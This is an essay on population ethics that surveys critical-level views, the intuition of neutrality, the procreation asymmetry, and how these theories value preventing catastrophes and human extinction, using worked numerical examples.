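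A positive c doesn't fully avoid the repugnant conclusion either. When c is 5, each life at 6 adds 1, so 951 of them are better than the ten people at 100. We could accept this if a life at 6 were quite good. But Thornley points out that the added pain of a hangnail and the lost pleasure of a gumdrop could move a life from just above c to just below it. If lives just above c are quite good, lives just below it are almost as good, yet enough of them would be worse than any population in agony. Setting c higher makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept but makes this second result harder to accept.

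The hangnail also matters far too much. If it lowers a life from just above c to just below it, one life without the hangnail is better than a billion otherwise identical lives with it.

### The intuition of neutrality

If there is a single critical level, almost every new person makes the world better or worse. Many people don't think about having children this way. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, and takes it to mean that, for a wide range of good lives, a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her.

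The intuition of neutrality affects public decisions. When a government makes roads safer, some of the people it saves go on to have children, who have children of their own. The descendants' total well-being will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. Economists leave these descendants out when they estimate the value of road safety, and Broome thinks only the intuition of neutrality could justify this.

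If the explanation were that the world already has enough people, and that each new one leaves fewer resources for the rest, we should be pleased when people die, since those already alive use resources too. But we spend a great deal on keeping people alive.

Broome shares the intuition, but argues that "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good". Suppose four people each have a welfare of 50, and we can add a fifth:

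| World | The four people | The fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | doesn't exist |
| B | 50 each | 30 |
| C | 50 each | 20 |

If adding someone at 30 is exactly as good as not adding her, then B is exactly as good as A. If the same is true at 20, then C is exactly as good as A, so B and C are equally good. But B is better than C, because it is better for the fifth person and the same for everyone else. So there is at most one level at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding her.

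### Neutral without being equally good

The natural fallback is to say that worlds with and without the fifth person are incomparable, just as the loss of the pyramids may be incomparable with the extinction of the panda. If B and C are both incomparable with A, B can still be better than C.

We can build this into the formula by using a range of critical levels. One population is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high at *every* c in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 4, one person at 5 is incomparable with three people at 2, because the three people score higher when c is 0 and the one person scores higher when c is 4.

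Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it swallows gains and losses that have nothing to do with the new person. Thornley gives the arithmetic for a range from 0 to 4:

| Population | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 20 | 20 | 16 |
| The same person at 19, and a new person at 2 | 21 | 13 |
| The same person at 18, and two new people at 2 | 22 | 10 |

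The original person gets worse off in each row, and the only other change is that we add people, which is supposed to be neutral. A loss plus something neutral should be a loss. But each row is incomparable with the others, so no row is worse than the one before. We could go on until the original person's life was dreadful, provided we added enough people at 2.

Broome reaches the same result without the formula. Suppose a man will live to eighty. Adding a woman whose life is in the neutral range doesn't, by assumption, make things worse. Shortening the man's life to sixty is then an improvement if the woman's life gets better by more than enough to make up for it, while staying in the range. So the final outcome can't be worse than the original, even though the man has lost twenty years and the only addition is a "neutral" person.

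This matters because large harms usually change the number of people who ever live. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions, which seems terrible. It will also make the population larger or smaller for centuries, as people migrate and those who die early leave fewer descendants. If that change is neutral in the greedy way, the combined effect will probably be neutral too, despite the deaths, and we won't be able to say that global warming is bad. Broome considers this absurd and gives up the intuition as a claim about value.

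Some philosophers, including Rabinowicz and Gustafsson, accept greedy neutrality. They can say that the word "neutral" is misleading. If we can't rank adding a person against not adding them, the addition doesn't simply count as zero when we sum up an outcome's value, so it shouldn't be surprising that we also can't rank an outcome that includes it. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to do about global warming.

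Giving up the intuition also has uncomfortable consequences. Broome admits that we would then have to count all the descendants, and that their number may matter more than anything else about a policy. We couldn't assume that global warming is bad just because it will kill millions. Counting later well-being for less would shrink the problem, but a discount rate large enough to help would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars count as far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. He suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. Having a child might make the world better without it being wrong for a couple not to have one.

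A range of critical levels also leaves some apparent incomparability unexplained. If two populations both contain n people, each critical level c subtracts the same amount, n × c, from both totals. The population with more welfare therefore scores higher at every c, so populations of equal size are always comparable. But Thornley compares a turbulent life of great joys and crushing lows with a drab life of Muzak and potatoes. Neither may seem better, and improving the drab life slightly by adding ketchup may not make it better than the turbulent one. If so, at least some incomparability comes from what lives contain rather than their number, which supports Thornley's idea that good and bad things have no precise exchange rate.

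### The procreation asymmetry

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a child who will suffer terribly. The procreation asymmetry combines this judgement with the intuition of neutrality, holding that there is a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people for their own sake. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes this claim about reasons from the claim about value that miserable lives make the world worse while happy lives don't make it better.

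A range of critical levels that starts at 0 and has no upper limit implies the asymmetry about value. A life at −10 has a negative score at every critical level c in the range, so adding it is worse. A life at 50 has a positive score when c is 0 and a negative one when c is 100, so adding it is neither better nor worse. But this only restates the asymmetry in numbers and doesn't explain why a life's misery counts against creating it if its happiness doesn't count in favour.

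Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the asymmetry is appealing only at first sight, and that whatever is right in it follows from more familiar principles. Attempts to explain the asymmetry therefore also test whether we should believe it.

### Nebel's conditional goods

Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a view he calls asymmetric comparativism, which holds that a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is incomparable with never existing.

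Nebel explains this with conditional desires. Suppose you want to scratch your nose if it itches. There are three possibilities:

- Your nose itches and you scratch it, so the desire is satisfied.
- Your nose itches and you can't scratch it, so the desire is frustrated.
- Your nose doesn't itch, so the desire is cancelled.

Suppose you want to scratch any itch you have. Scratching an itch satisfies this desire, leaving it unscratched frustrates the desire, and having no itch cancels it. If you are rational, you will prefer both satisfaction and cancellation to frustration, but the desire gives you no reason to prefer satisfaction to cancellation. Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is likewise good only on some condition that requires her to exist. On this view, a happy life satisfies these conditional goods, a miserable life frustrates them, and never existing cancels them.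 So never existing is better for a person than misery, but neither better nor worse for her than happiness.

He finds support in judgements about early death. An asteroid may kill both Ziggy, a newly conceived embryo, and Addie, who is twenty. Each would otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years than she would. If both would instead live in misery until eighty, the asteroid seems better for Ziggy, because it spares him twenty more years of suffering than it spares her. As we imagine Ziggy's life getting shorter, losing happiness seems to matter less, while escaping misery seems to matter just as much. It is natural to think the same holds if his life never begins.

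The analogy works well for itches, since scratching is good because it removes one. Pleasure may be different, because a concert needn't remove anything to be good. Nebel argues that we don't regret, for a rock's sake, that it feels no pleasure, even if we could make it conscious and happy. That is plausible, but someone who thinks happiness is good without conditions will say we don't regret it because there is no one for whose sake we could regret it. Nebel accepts that his explanation is unlikely to persuade people who don't already find the asymmetry attractive.

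### Does the asymmetry make having children wrong?

If happy lives are never better than no lives, it may seem wrong to have children at all. Nebel describes three versions of the problem:

- A policy will create a million happy people and one whose life is slightly bad. It is worse for that one person and better for nobody.
- A child will almost certainly be happy but might be miserable. Having the child might be worse for her and can't be better for her.
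- A child will have a happy life with some pain in it. The pain makes existing worse in one respect, and nothing makes it better in any respect.

This is close to Benatar's argument about Anna's migraine, except that Nebel regards the good in a life as incomparable with its absence. He replies that an option can be worse in one respect and better in none without being worse overall. Suppose three options affect three people, and that a good life at 50 or 51 is incomparable with never existing:

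| | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50 | 51 | never exists |
| Option B | 51 | never exists | 50 |
| Option C | never exists | 50 | 51 |

B is better than A for Ida and worse for nobody. C is better than B for Kay and worse for nobody. A is better than C for Jon and worse for nobody. If "better for someone and worse for nobody" always meant "better", the three options would form a circle, each worse than the next.

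The reply shows that the principle behind the objection is false as a general rule about betterness. But an opponent could adopt a similar rule about right and wrong and apply it only to choices between two options, where no circle can arise. The choice whether to have a particular child may be one of these. It also remains unclear what makes up for the one bad life if the million happy ones are no improvement. Nebel says he hasn't supplied a complete theory.

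People who want to keep the asymmetry without condemning almost all procreation have a reason to welcome greedy neutrality, which Broome finds absurd. If the critical level c ranges from 0 upwards, adding one person at −10 and nine at 50 scores +440 when c is 0 and −560 when c is 100, so it is not worse than adding nobody. The nine happy lives are neutral additions, but they stop the miserable life from making the outcome worse. If neutral additions could never do this, a single miserable life would make any new generation a change for the worse.

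Another answer is about reasons instead of value. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) distinguishes reasons that can make an act required from reasons that can only make it permissible, by defeating the case against it. A child's future happiness could be a reason of the second kind, which would justify accepting a small risk of misery without obliging anyone to have children. This matches what many parents believe, though we would still want to know why future misery can make an act required if future happiness can only make one permissible.

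### Bader's shortening argument

Bader thinks that a life, whether happy or miserable, can't be better or worse than no life, so he can't explain the asymmetry by the value of outcomes. He can easily explain why we have no reason to create happy people, because on his view existing isn't better than not existing. To explain why we shouldn't create miserable people, he adds a test for consistency.

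Bader argues that creating a life that is miserable throughout is inconsistent with a commitment to do what is best for the person at every moment of it. Such a life would be better if it lasted forty years instead of eighty, better still if it lasted twenty, and so on. Suppose someone could end the life at any moment and always did so when a shorter life would be better. Whatever moment we pick, she would already have ended the life earlier, so she could never let it begin. A happy life can exist consistently with a commitment to let it continue, but that consistency gives us no reason to create it.

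Some miserable lives begin well. A life might rise from 0 to 10 and then fall to −30, so the best time to end it would be at its peak. For these lives, Bader compares each early ending with letting the life run its full course. Every early ending is better than −30, so the same argument rules the life out.

The argument works only if lives have no shortest possible length, since otherwise there would be a first stretch of life that nobody could cut short. It also seems indirect, because the obvious reason not to create a tormented child is the torment. This reason should be stronger when the torment is worse, but the inconsistency is the same whether the life contains a constant mild ache or decades of torture, so something else has to explain how strong the reason is.

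### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick starts from the idea that well-being matters because people matter, not the other way round. If Anna exists and is unhappy, her unhappiness should concern us. If she never exists, she isn't happy either, but there is nobody who is missing out on happiness, so we have no reason to create her just so that she will be happy.

Like Bader, he compares this with promising. Being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it, but knowing that you would break it is a reason not to. Needs can work the same way. A climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask, and not having one is a reason to stay at home, but having one isn't by itself a reason to climb.

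Frick says that I have a reason to *(if I create a person, make her life worth living)*. The brackets show that the reason applies to the whole conditional, so I can comply by giving the person a good life or by not creating anyone. If I know that any child I had would be miserable, I can comply only by not having a child, so I have a reason not to have one. If the child would be happy, I can comply either way, and I have no reason to prefer one to the other.

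Without the brackets, the rule would be that *if I create a person, then I have a reason to make her life worth living*. I would have this reason only after creating her, so it could not count against creating a miserable person.

The weak point is the assumption that creating no one meets the standard. If creating a miserable person fails it, while creating a happy person or no one meets it, then the standard already treats misery as worse than no life and happiness as no better. Frick recognises this asymmetry, which is why he first argues separately that we have no reason to create happy people. On that argument, Anna's lack of happiness doesn't matter if she never exists. But her freedom from agony presumably doesn't matter then either, so the argument alone can't explain why avoiding her misery is a success.

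Several philosophers raised objections of this kind after Frick published a version of the theory as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Bykvist and Campbell, in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), find the account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it depends on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect repeats the original. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies with promises and similar cases fail.

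*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Frick's starting point, which is his criticism that total utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers of well-being. It argues that we could value each person as irreplaceable and still think it good that more people exist. I find this convincing. A parent can think that no child could replace her first and still be glad, for the second child's sake, that she had another.

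### Complaints and choices

Piller explains the asymmetry by saying that only the miserable child could complain. This is simple and appealing, but Thornley points out that this kind of account is incomplete. The asymmetry alone isn't enough to decide what to do when we can create more than one person, or when a new person would help or harm people who already exist.

Some theories that try to fill this gap make an act's wrongness depend partly on whether we perform it, since our choice determines who will exist to complain. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The Parent Trap* that such theories fail to deliver the asymmetry, because they can require us to create happy people. If so, the theories fail to explain why we need not create happy people, which is the half of the asymmetry that complaints seemed to explain best.

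### Is never existing like dying young?

In *The worseness of nonexistence*, Pummer challenges the asymmetry by arguing that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person than living a good life. He compares a being that exists only for a moment with one that falls just short of existing, and finds it implausible that the first could lose so much while the second loses nothing.

Pummer also assumes that the badness of death has no upper limit. The gap in value would therefore be larger if the life that death prevents were 1,080 years long instead of eighty, even though the two beings would still be almost identical. He argues that treating the line between being a person and not being one as vague doesn't solve the problem, because it would then be vague whether an enormous difference in value separates two nearly identical cases, which is about as hard to believe.

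Pummer's conclusion would have practical consequences. Health planners count the years of good life that people lose by dying early. Pummer asks whether, if never existing is also a loss, they should count the years that people lose by never being born.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"*, Magnus Vinding takes Pummer's argument to suggest that failing to create someone can be as bad as cutting a life short. He agrees that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, as when a person lives only to be tortured. But he thinks that an interest in continuing to live may develop gradually. A fetus might have no such interest at three months, a very slight one at four and a somewhat stronger one at five. Death would become worse as the interest grew, without a sudden jump. Many people who agree about Ziggy and Addie will accept this.

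Gradual interests alone do not preserve the asymmetry, though. If Ziggy has almost no interest in his future, escaping eighty years of misery also seems to do him almost no good. Nebel raises this problem for a similar theory by Jeff McMahan, in which the value of a person's future depends on her psychological connections to it. Vinding combines gradual interests with the idea that interests matter only if they exist. He can say that there is a reason to prevent a miserable life because it would create interests and then frustrate them, while a happy life would only satisfy interests that nobody needed to have. Like Nebel's and Frick's views, that answer depends on the claim that creating an interest and satisfying it is no better than never creating it.

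## What averting a catastrophe is worth

Once we can rank populations, we can say how much worse one outcome is than another. But we can't choose outcomes directly. The health service that vaccinated the town made an epidemic less likely, so to work out what the vaccination was worth, we need the probabilities of the outcomes as well as their values.

### Prevention as a difference

The usual method multiplies the two:

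value of prevention = (fall in the probability of the catastrophe) × (value of the outcome without it − value of the outcome with it)

Suppose each fever has a value of −5, so an epidemic of two thousand fevers has a value of −10,000, and the absence of fever has a value of 0. If the vaccine lowered the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, the campaign was worth 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, minus its cost. The campaign was very valuable even though the absence of fever is neutral. Adding 10,000 to the value of both outcomes would make the absence of fever look very good, but it wouldn't change the value of the campaign.

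The mayor and the visitor can therefore approve the same budget without settling whether the absence of fever is good. Anyone who accepts Zimmerman's later view that absences have no value would have to use the values of a healthy town and a sick town in the formula instead.

### Who benefits from a vaccine

The campaign spared two thousand people a fever, though nobody will ever know which people. To say that it benefited them, we have to compare their lives with the lives they would have had without it.

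Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) states in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms someone overall if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, give a version that also covers benefits and their size. If Ben would have caught the fever without the needle, the needle benefited him by 5, minus the harm of the sore arm. If he would have escaped the fever anyway, the needle harmed him slightly.

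The comparison is between whole lives, which matters when the fever is fatal. A life can be worse for being shorter, even though no moment in it is worse. This is how Broome (2012), in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, answers the worry that death never harms anyone because there is no time at which a dead person is worse off. His example is a book that loses its last chapter before publication and is six thousand words shorter, although no page in it has lost a word.

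### When a backup cause is waiting

Suppose Vera poisons the town's reservoir and a hundred people die. If she hadn't, Carl would have poisoned it a moment later, and the same people would have died just as soon. They are no worse off than they would have been without Vera's act, so on the counterfactual account she didn't harm them. Carl did nothing, so he didn't harm them either. This is the preemption problem. Immerman writes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that it has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the idea of harm altogether.

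Benefits have the same problem. If a second vaccination team would certainly have come if the first had not, then by this definition the first team benefited nobody.

Immerman proposes that we compare what someone did with what would have happened if she had done nothing. This works well when the culprit would otherwise have caused harm in another way. A thief who steals your bicycle, and would otherwise have burned down your garage, has still left you worse off than if he had done nothing. It is less clear how this helps with Vera, because Carl would have acted if she had done nothing.

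Another approach is to ask what an event caused. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline, which in its simplest form compares how someone is after an event with how she was before. On this account, Vera harmed the people she poisoned, because they were alive before and her poison killed them. But a parallel account of benefit would have trouble with the vaccine, because Ben is no healthier after the vaccination than he was the day before. In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme keeps the counterfactual comparison but argues that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises.

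We can value prevention without choosing between these repairs. A health service deciding where to send the first team needs to know that the second team will come anyway, because the money would then do more good elsewhere. The backup case is a serious objection to a theory of who harmed or benefited whom, but not to measuring the value of prevention by the difference it makes.

It does show that we need to be careful about whether we measure the difference each team makes or the difference they make together. If each team stays at home because it expects the other to come, the epidemic arrives. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act and ignore what people do together. The two teams together prevent two thousand fevers, even if neither makes a difference once the other has set out.

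Peet and Pitcovski raise the further difficulty that if physical processes are a matter of chance, there may be no fact about how Ben's life would have gone without the needle. He would probably have spent a week in bed, but he might have died, or met his future wife at the clinic. They argue that, on the standard approach to such "what if" questions, the value of any event for a person could then be anything from terrible to excellent. When deciding about prevention, we can weight each possibility by its probability. This won't settle whether the needle actually benefited Ben, but the health service doesn't need to know that to make its decision.

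A backup cause can also arrive centuries later. If humanity avoids extinction this century but faces a 10% risk in every later century, it will last nine more centuries on average. If the later risk is 1%, humanity will last 99 more on average, so the same rescue today achieves eleven times as much. In a passage quoted in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, Christian Tarsney concludes that we have reason to favour changes that are likely to last and whose opposites would also have lasted. Preventing extinction meets both conditions only if the later risks are small, because extinction would certainly last but survival might not.

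People who believe that extinction is likely may also do less to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, models people who discount the future because they might die and because humanity might go extinct. Having children can partly offset the impatience caused by their own mortality, but the risk of extinction always makes them more impatient, since it is better to consume before the end. This finding is about people's incentives, whereas a planner who cares equally about people at all times would discount future lives only for the chance that those lives never happen, which prevention can reduce.

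### One future and three ways to lose it

For larger catastrophes, most of the difficulty lies in the difference between the outcomes. Suppose that if all goes well, 100 billion people will live after us, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. Three catastrophes could prevent this:

- Impoverishment would leave 100 billion people at a welfare of 20.
- Lasting misery would leave 100 billion people at −20.
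- Extinction would mean that none of these people ever live.

Using the formula in which each person adds her welfare minus the critical level c, the totals in billions of units are:

| Outcome | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 40 | Value if c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 5,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Impoverishment | 2,000 | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Lasting misery | −2,000 | −6,000 | −8,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

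In every column, impoverishment is 3,000 billion units worse than the good future, and lasting misery is 7,000 billion units worse. Both outcomes contain as many people as the good future, so we subtract c the same number of times from each total, and c cancels out when we compare them.

With extinction, c does not cancel out, because one side of the comparison has no future people. Extinction is a loss of 5,000 billion if c is 0, a loss of 1,000 billion if c is 40, and a gain of 1,000 billion if c is 60. On the intuition of neutrality, it is neither a loss nor a gain. On minimalist views, too, the missing happiness is no loss.

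Lasting misery is worse than extinction by 2,000 billion if the critical level c is 0 and by 6,000 billion if c is 40. So a higher critical level makes extinction look better compared with every inhabited future, good or bad.

The value of c affects how we should spend money. Lowering the probability of impoverishment by one percentage point is worth 30 billion units whatever c is. Lowering the probability of extinction by one point, with the good future in its place, is worth 50 billion if c is 0 and 10 billion if c is 40. Preventing extinction is more important than preventing impoverishment only if c is below 20, the welfare of the people in the impoverished future. If c is above 20, the formula implies that it would be better if those people never lived.

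Real disasters usually change the size of the population as well. If impoverishment left 80 billion people at 20 instead of 100 billion at 50, the loss would be 3,400 billion if c is 0 and 2,600 billion if c is 40. The value of c affects the size of the loss, but it would have to be absurdly high (above 170) to turn the loss into a gain.

The zero clearly drops out of the comparison when the *same people* live in both outcomes. Under the formula, it also drops out when the same *number* of people live in both, even if they are different people, which is more controversial. A disaster that changes who meets whom will soon change who is born, so most of the people in the impoverished future would not have existed in the good one. Their lives are good for them, and they could not have had better ones. Parfit's example is a risky energy policy that could cause catastrophes in the distant future.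 Choosing it would be worse for no one, because the people a catastrophe killed would never have lived under the safer policy. Parfit still thought there must be an objection to the policy, but admitted that he had not found the principle behind it. He suggested concealing from those who decide about nuclear energy that such a choice would be worse for no one.

Feit (2015), in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, argues that actual people have a well-being of zero in alternatives where they never exist. If we avert extinction and the 100 billion are born, we have then benefited each of them by 50. But if extinction happens, they never become actual, and Feit's proposal gives us no reason to say that extinction harmed them.

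Broome thinks the world can be worse even if it is worse for no one. He applies this to a couple who decide not to have a child. He doesn't claim that the world is worse without the child, only that the lack of a victim doesn't settle whether it is.

### The people alive now

So far the example leaves out everyone alive when the catastrophe happens. We should count them separately, because they exist whether or not we avert it, so c cancels for them.

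Suppose eight billion people are alive and a violent extinction would deprive each of them of 20 units of lifetime welfare. Together they would lose 160 billion units, whatever we think about future people. If we also count the people who would never exist, the loss is 5,160 billion units if c is 0 and 1,160 billion if c is 40. On the intuition of neutrality, the loss is 160 billion, still far worse than any war in history. If c is 60, extinction is a net gain of 840 billion, which many people will take as a reason to reject so high a critical level.

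If humanity instead ended peacefully because nobody chose to have children, most of the 160 billion would disappear. A few people might be lonely in old age, and the last of them would have nobody to look after them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was "very much greater".

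His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilization were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed, and the war that kills everyone would prevent all the rest of that history.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would care about the lost happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would mind the end of humanity because the greatest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. This second argument is based on the value of achievements rather than lives, so it doesn't need a critical level, but it does need an assumption about what people would do with the time.

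In the example, Parfit's comparison depends heavily on the survivors. If 1% of eight billion people survive and their descendants eventually reach the good future, the war that kills the other 99% destroys about 158 billion units. Killing the remaining 1% would destroy under 2 billion more through their deaths, plus the whole future. If c is 0, that future is worth 5,000 billion, and Parfit is right by a wide margin.

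But if the survivors never rebuild and their descendants are impoverished, the 99% war is about 3,158 billion units worse than peace. Killing everyone is only another 2,002 billion worse, because the future it destroys would have been poorer. The greater difference is then between peace and the 99% war, as most people think, though not for the reason they usually have in mind. According to the intuition of neutrality, the missing generations don't count, so most people's ranking is right even if the survivors recover.

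### Very large numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a research programme around this kind of loss. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) summarises his definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. If humanity survives, the number of future lives could be astronomically large, so even slightly reducing such a risk would have enormous expected value.

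*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) gives a figure of 10¹⁶ future people, possibly vastly more. A one-in-a-million chance of that many lives is equivalent to ten billion lives, more than the eight billion people alive now. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) defends the general conclusion, called strong longtermism, that in many situations the most important feature of what we do is its effect on the long-run future. The defence relies on the claim that it makes no moral difference *when* something good or bad happens.

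Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and a permanently limited future, which differ greatly in the example. A permanently limited future may contain as many people as a good one, in which case the critical level, c, cancels out. With extinction it doesn't, and a large population makes the answer more sensitive to c rather than more certain. If 10¹⁶ people would have lived at level 50, their absence is a vast loss when c is 40 and a vast gain when c is 60. Broome's position is roughly the same. Frick quotes him as saying that we must expect the absences caused by extinction to be either good or bad. Broome finds it more plausible that they are bad but thinks we have much more work to do before we can be sure.

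*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive or negative value overall. On the strong form of this view, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities. But some kinds of prevention would still have value even if we were completely ignorant. If we can turn lasting misery into the good future, we gain 7,000 billion units, however likely each was to begin with.

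Attitudes to risk matter too. Multiplying values by probabilities treats a fair gamble as exactly as good as its average. Mogensen also considers risk-weighted expected value, which allows a cautious person to give more weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose c is 0 and survival has an even chance of leading to the good future, at 5,000, or to lasting misery, at −2,000. The ordinary expected value is 1,500, so survival beats extinction. One cautious rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of its probability:

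−2,000 + (0.5)² × 7,000 = −250

By that rule, extinction is better. Someone who considers preventing extinction the cautious choice has to assume either that lasting misery is unlikely or that the rule is the wrong account of caution.

### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Thomas asks how accepting the procreation asymmetry affects the argument from large numbers. If we have no obligation to create happy people, extinction seems to be bad only because of the eight billion deaths. But the asymmetry is usually stated for cases in which we know how people's lives will go. In real choices we never know this, and Thomas found that existing theories of the asymmetry gave almost no guidance about risk.

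He fills the gap with three principles. Here is the rough idea, applied to what people would get under two options:

- It makes no difference *in which circumstances* a person would get one level of welfare under the first option and another under the second, as long as the probability of each such pair stays the same.
- It makes no difference *which person* gets each pair, as long as the number of people who do stays the same in every circumstance.
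- It makes no difference if we multiply the number of people with each pattern of gains and losses by the same factor.

Thomas proves that, given these principles, our verdicts about risk-free choices determine all our verdicts about risky ones. For instance, if we maximise total welfare when we know the outcomes, we must maximise expected total welfare when we don't.

He then sketches a theory of the asymmetry that works in both settings. To compare two outcomes, we add up three things. We count the effect on people who exist in both outcomes. We also count any difference in welfare between equal numbers of people who exist in only one of them, so improving the future matters even if different people live in it. Finally, if one outcome has surplus people, their welfare counts only if it is negative. For the 100 billion future people, the results in billions of units are:

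| Choice | What counts |
|---|---|
| Good future instead of impoverishment | +3,000 |
| Good future instead of lasting misery | +7,000 |
| Good future instead of extinction | 0 |
| Lasting misery instead of extinction | −2,000 |

When there is risk, we use expected numbers and expected welfare instead. Lowering the chance of lasting misery from 10% to 5%, and raising the chance of the good future by the same amount, is worth 350 billion units. Lowering the chance of extinction by five percentage points has no value for future people, though it still protects people alive now.

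In Thomas's theory, the asymmetry does not make extinction desirable merely because any long future will contain some miserable people. This is because the theory counts the surplus people's welfare together. If survival leads to either the good future or lasting misery, future people give us a reason to prefer extinction only if the chance of misery is above five in seven, or about 71%.

The theory implies that we shouldn't make people who exist anyway even slightly worse off just to create extra happy people. Thomas calls this the "hard" verdict and says that views that imply it are probably the most popular. A "soft" view would permit the sacrifice but not require it.

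The hard verdict implies that "ought to choose" isn't transitive. Suppose that the good future would cost the present generation 100 billion units, while impoverishment and a peaceful extinction would cost it nothing. We ought to choose the good future over impoverishment, since future people gain far more than we lose. We ought to choose extinction over the good future, because only the cost counts. But it's not true that we ought to choose extinction over impoverishment, because there the total is zero. Expected utility theory can't be applied in the usual way, because it assumes transitivity. For choices among three or more options, Thomas suggests borrowing from methods that voting theorists designed for cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

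His practical conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Many versions of the asymmetry require present people to make sacrifices for the future, and a great many support making bad future lives fewer and less bad.

### Reasons that don't depend on adding people

Some philosophers look for an objection to extinction that doesn't treat unborn people as a loss. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's 2017 paper *What's wrong with human extinction?* considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would keep millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules no one could reasonably reject. Under this theory, only individuals can raise objections. People who are never born can't object, and civilization isn't an individual, so she accepts only the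 pain or death and the trauma as reasons.

This explains well why a war that kills everyone would be wrong. But it implies that nothing is wrong with a peaceful extinction in which no one suffers. Some readers will accept that, since it is hard to see whom the last generation has wronged. Others will think the theory overlooks the main problem with extinction, which is that there would be no people afterwards.

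Finneron-Burns and Frick deny that the loss of potential happy lives makes causing extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge their assumptions about merely possible people. One could do so by saying, as Bykvist and the later Parfit do, that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. A contractualist could then ask why only comparative losses should ground an objection. Finneron-Burns can still reply that if the person is never born, no one exists to raise the objection.

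Frick's own argument rests on humanity's final value, but he admits that not everything valuable calls for efforts to preserve it. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to him that we don't honour a concert by making it last as long as possible. Frick suggests that we *savour* things that are by nature short-lived and *cherish* things that can last if we take care of them, such as persons, languages and species. The distinction is attractive, but it doesn't explain why humanity belongs with the things to cherish. Frick also takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are, so we can't yet weigh them against the 160 billion units or anything else.

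Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. In a review of his book, Greaves lists the four kinds of reason Scheffler gives for caring about future generations: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. The reasons of interest arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after us. Someone compiling a dictionary of a dying language, for example, might see little point in finishing it if nobody would be alive to use it. On this account, we already have a stake in the survival of strangers, and we don't need a theory of population to see it. But these reasons depend on what living people value, so they would be weaker for a generation that had lost interest in such projects. Extinction might then seem less regrettable just because people had stopped caring.

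Several recent papers test whether humanity's existence adds anything to the value of people's lives. Owen Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025; abstract published by Queen's University) rejects both the utilitarian account and a popular alternative. Clifton objects to utilitarianism because a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. For instance, a thousand billion people at a welfare of 10 have twice the total welfare of the good future in the example. Utilitarianism would then imply that missing out on the dystopia is worse than missing out on the utopia, which seems wrong. The alternative holds that extinction is bad because rational activity would end. Clifton finds that it faces similar and more stubborn objections, because we have reason to make existing people rational but not to create more rational people.

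In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo defends part of the idea that humanity's existence has extra value. He distinguishes outright value views, on which survival has this value however people's lives go, from conditional value views, on which survival has it only if some condition holds, such as that the lives are worth living. He argues that recent criticisms weaken the outright views but don't affect many of the conditional ones.

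An outright view can imply that a future in which every life is bad is better than extinction. Suppose survival itself is worth 500 billion units and 100 billion people live at −4. Their misery adds up to −400 billion, which leaves a total of +100 billion, so the view implies that this future is better than extinction. A conditional view can avoid this implication by not counting the 500 billion in such a future.

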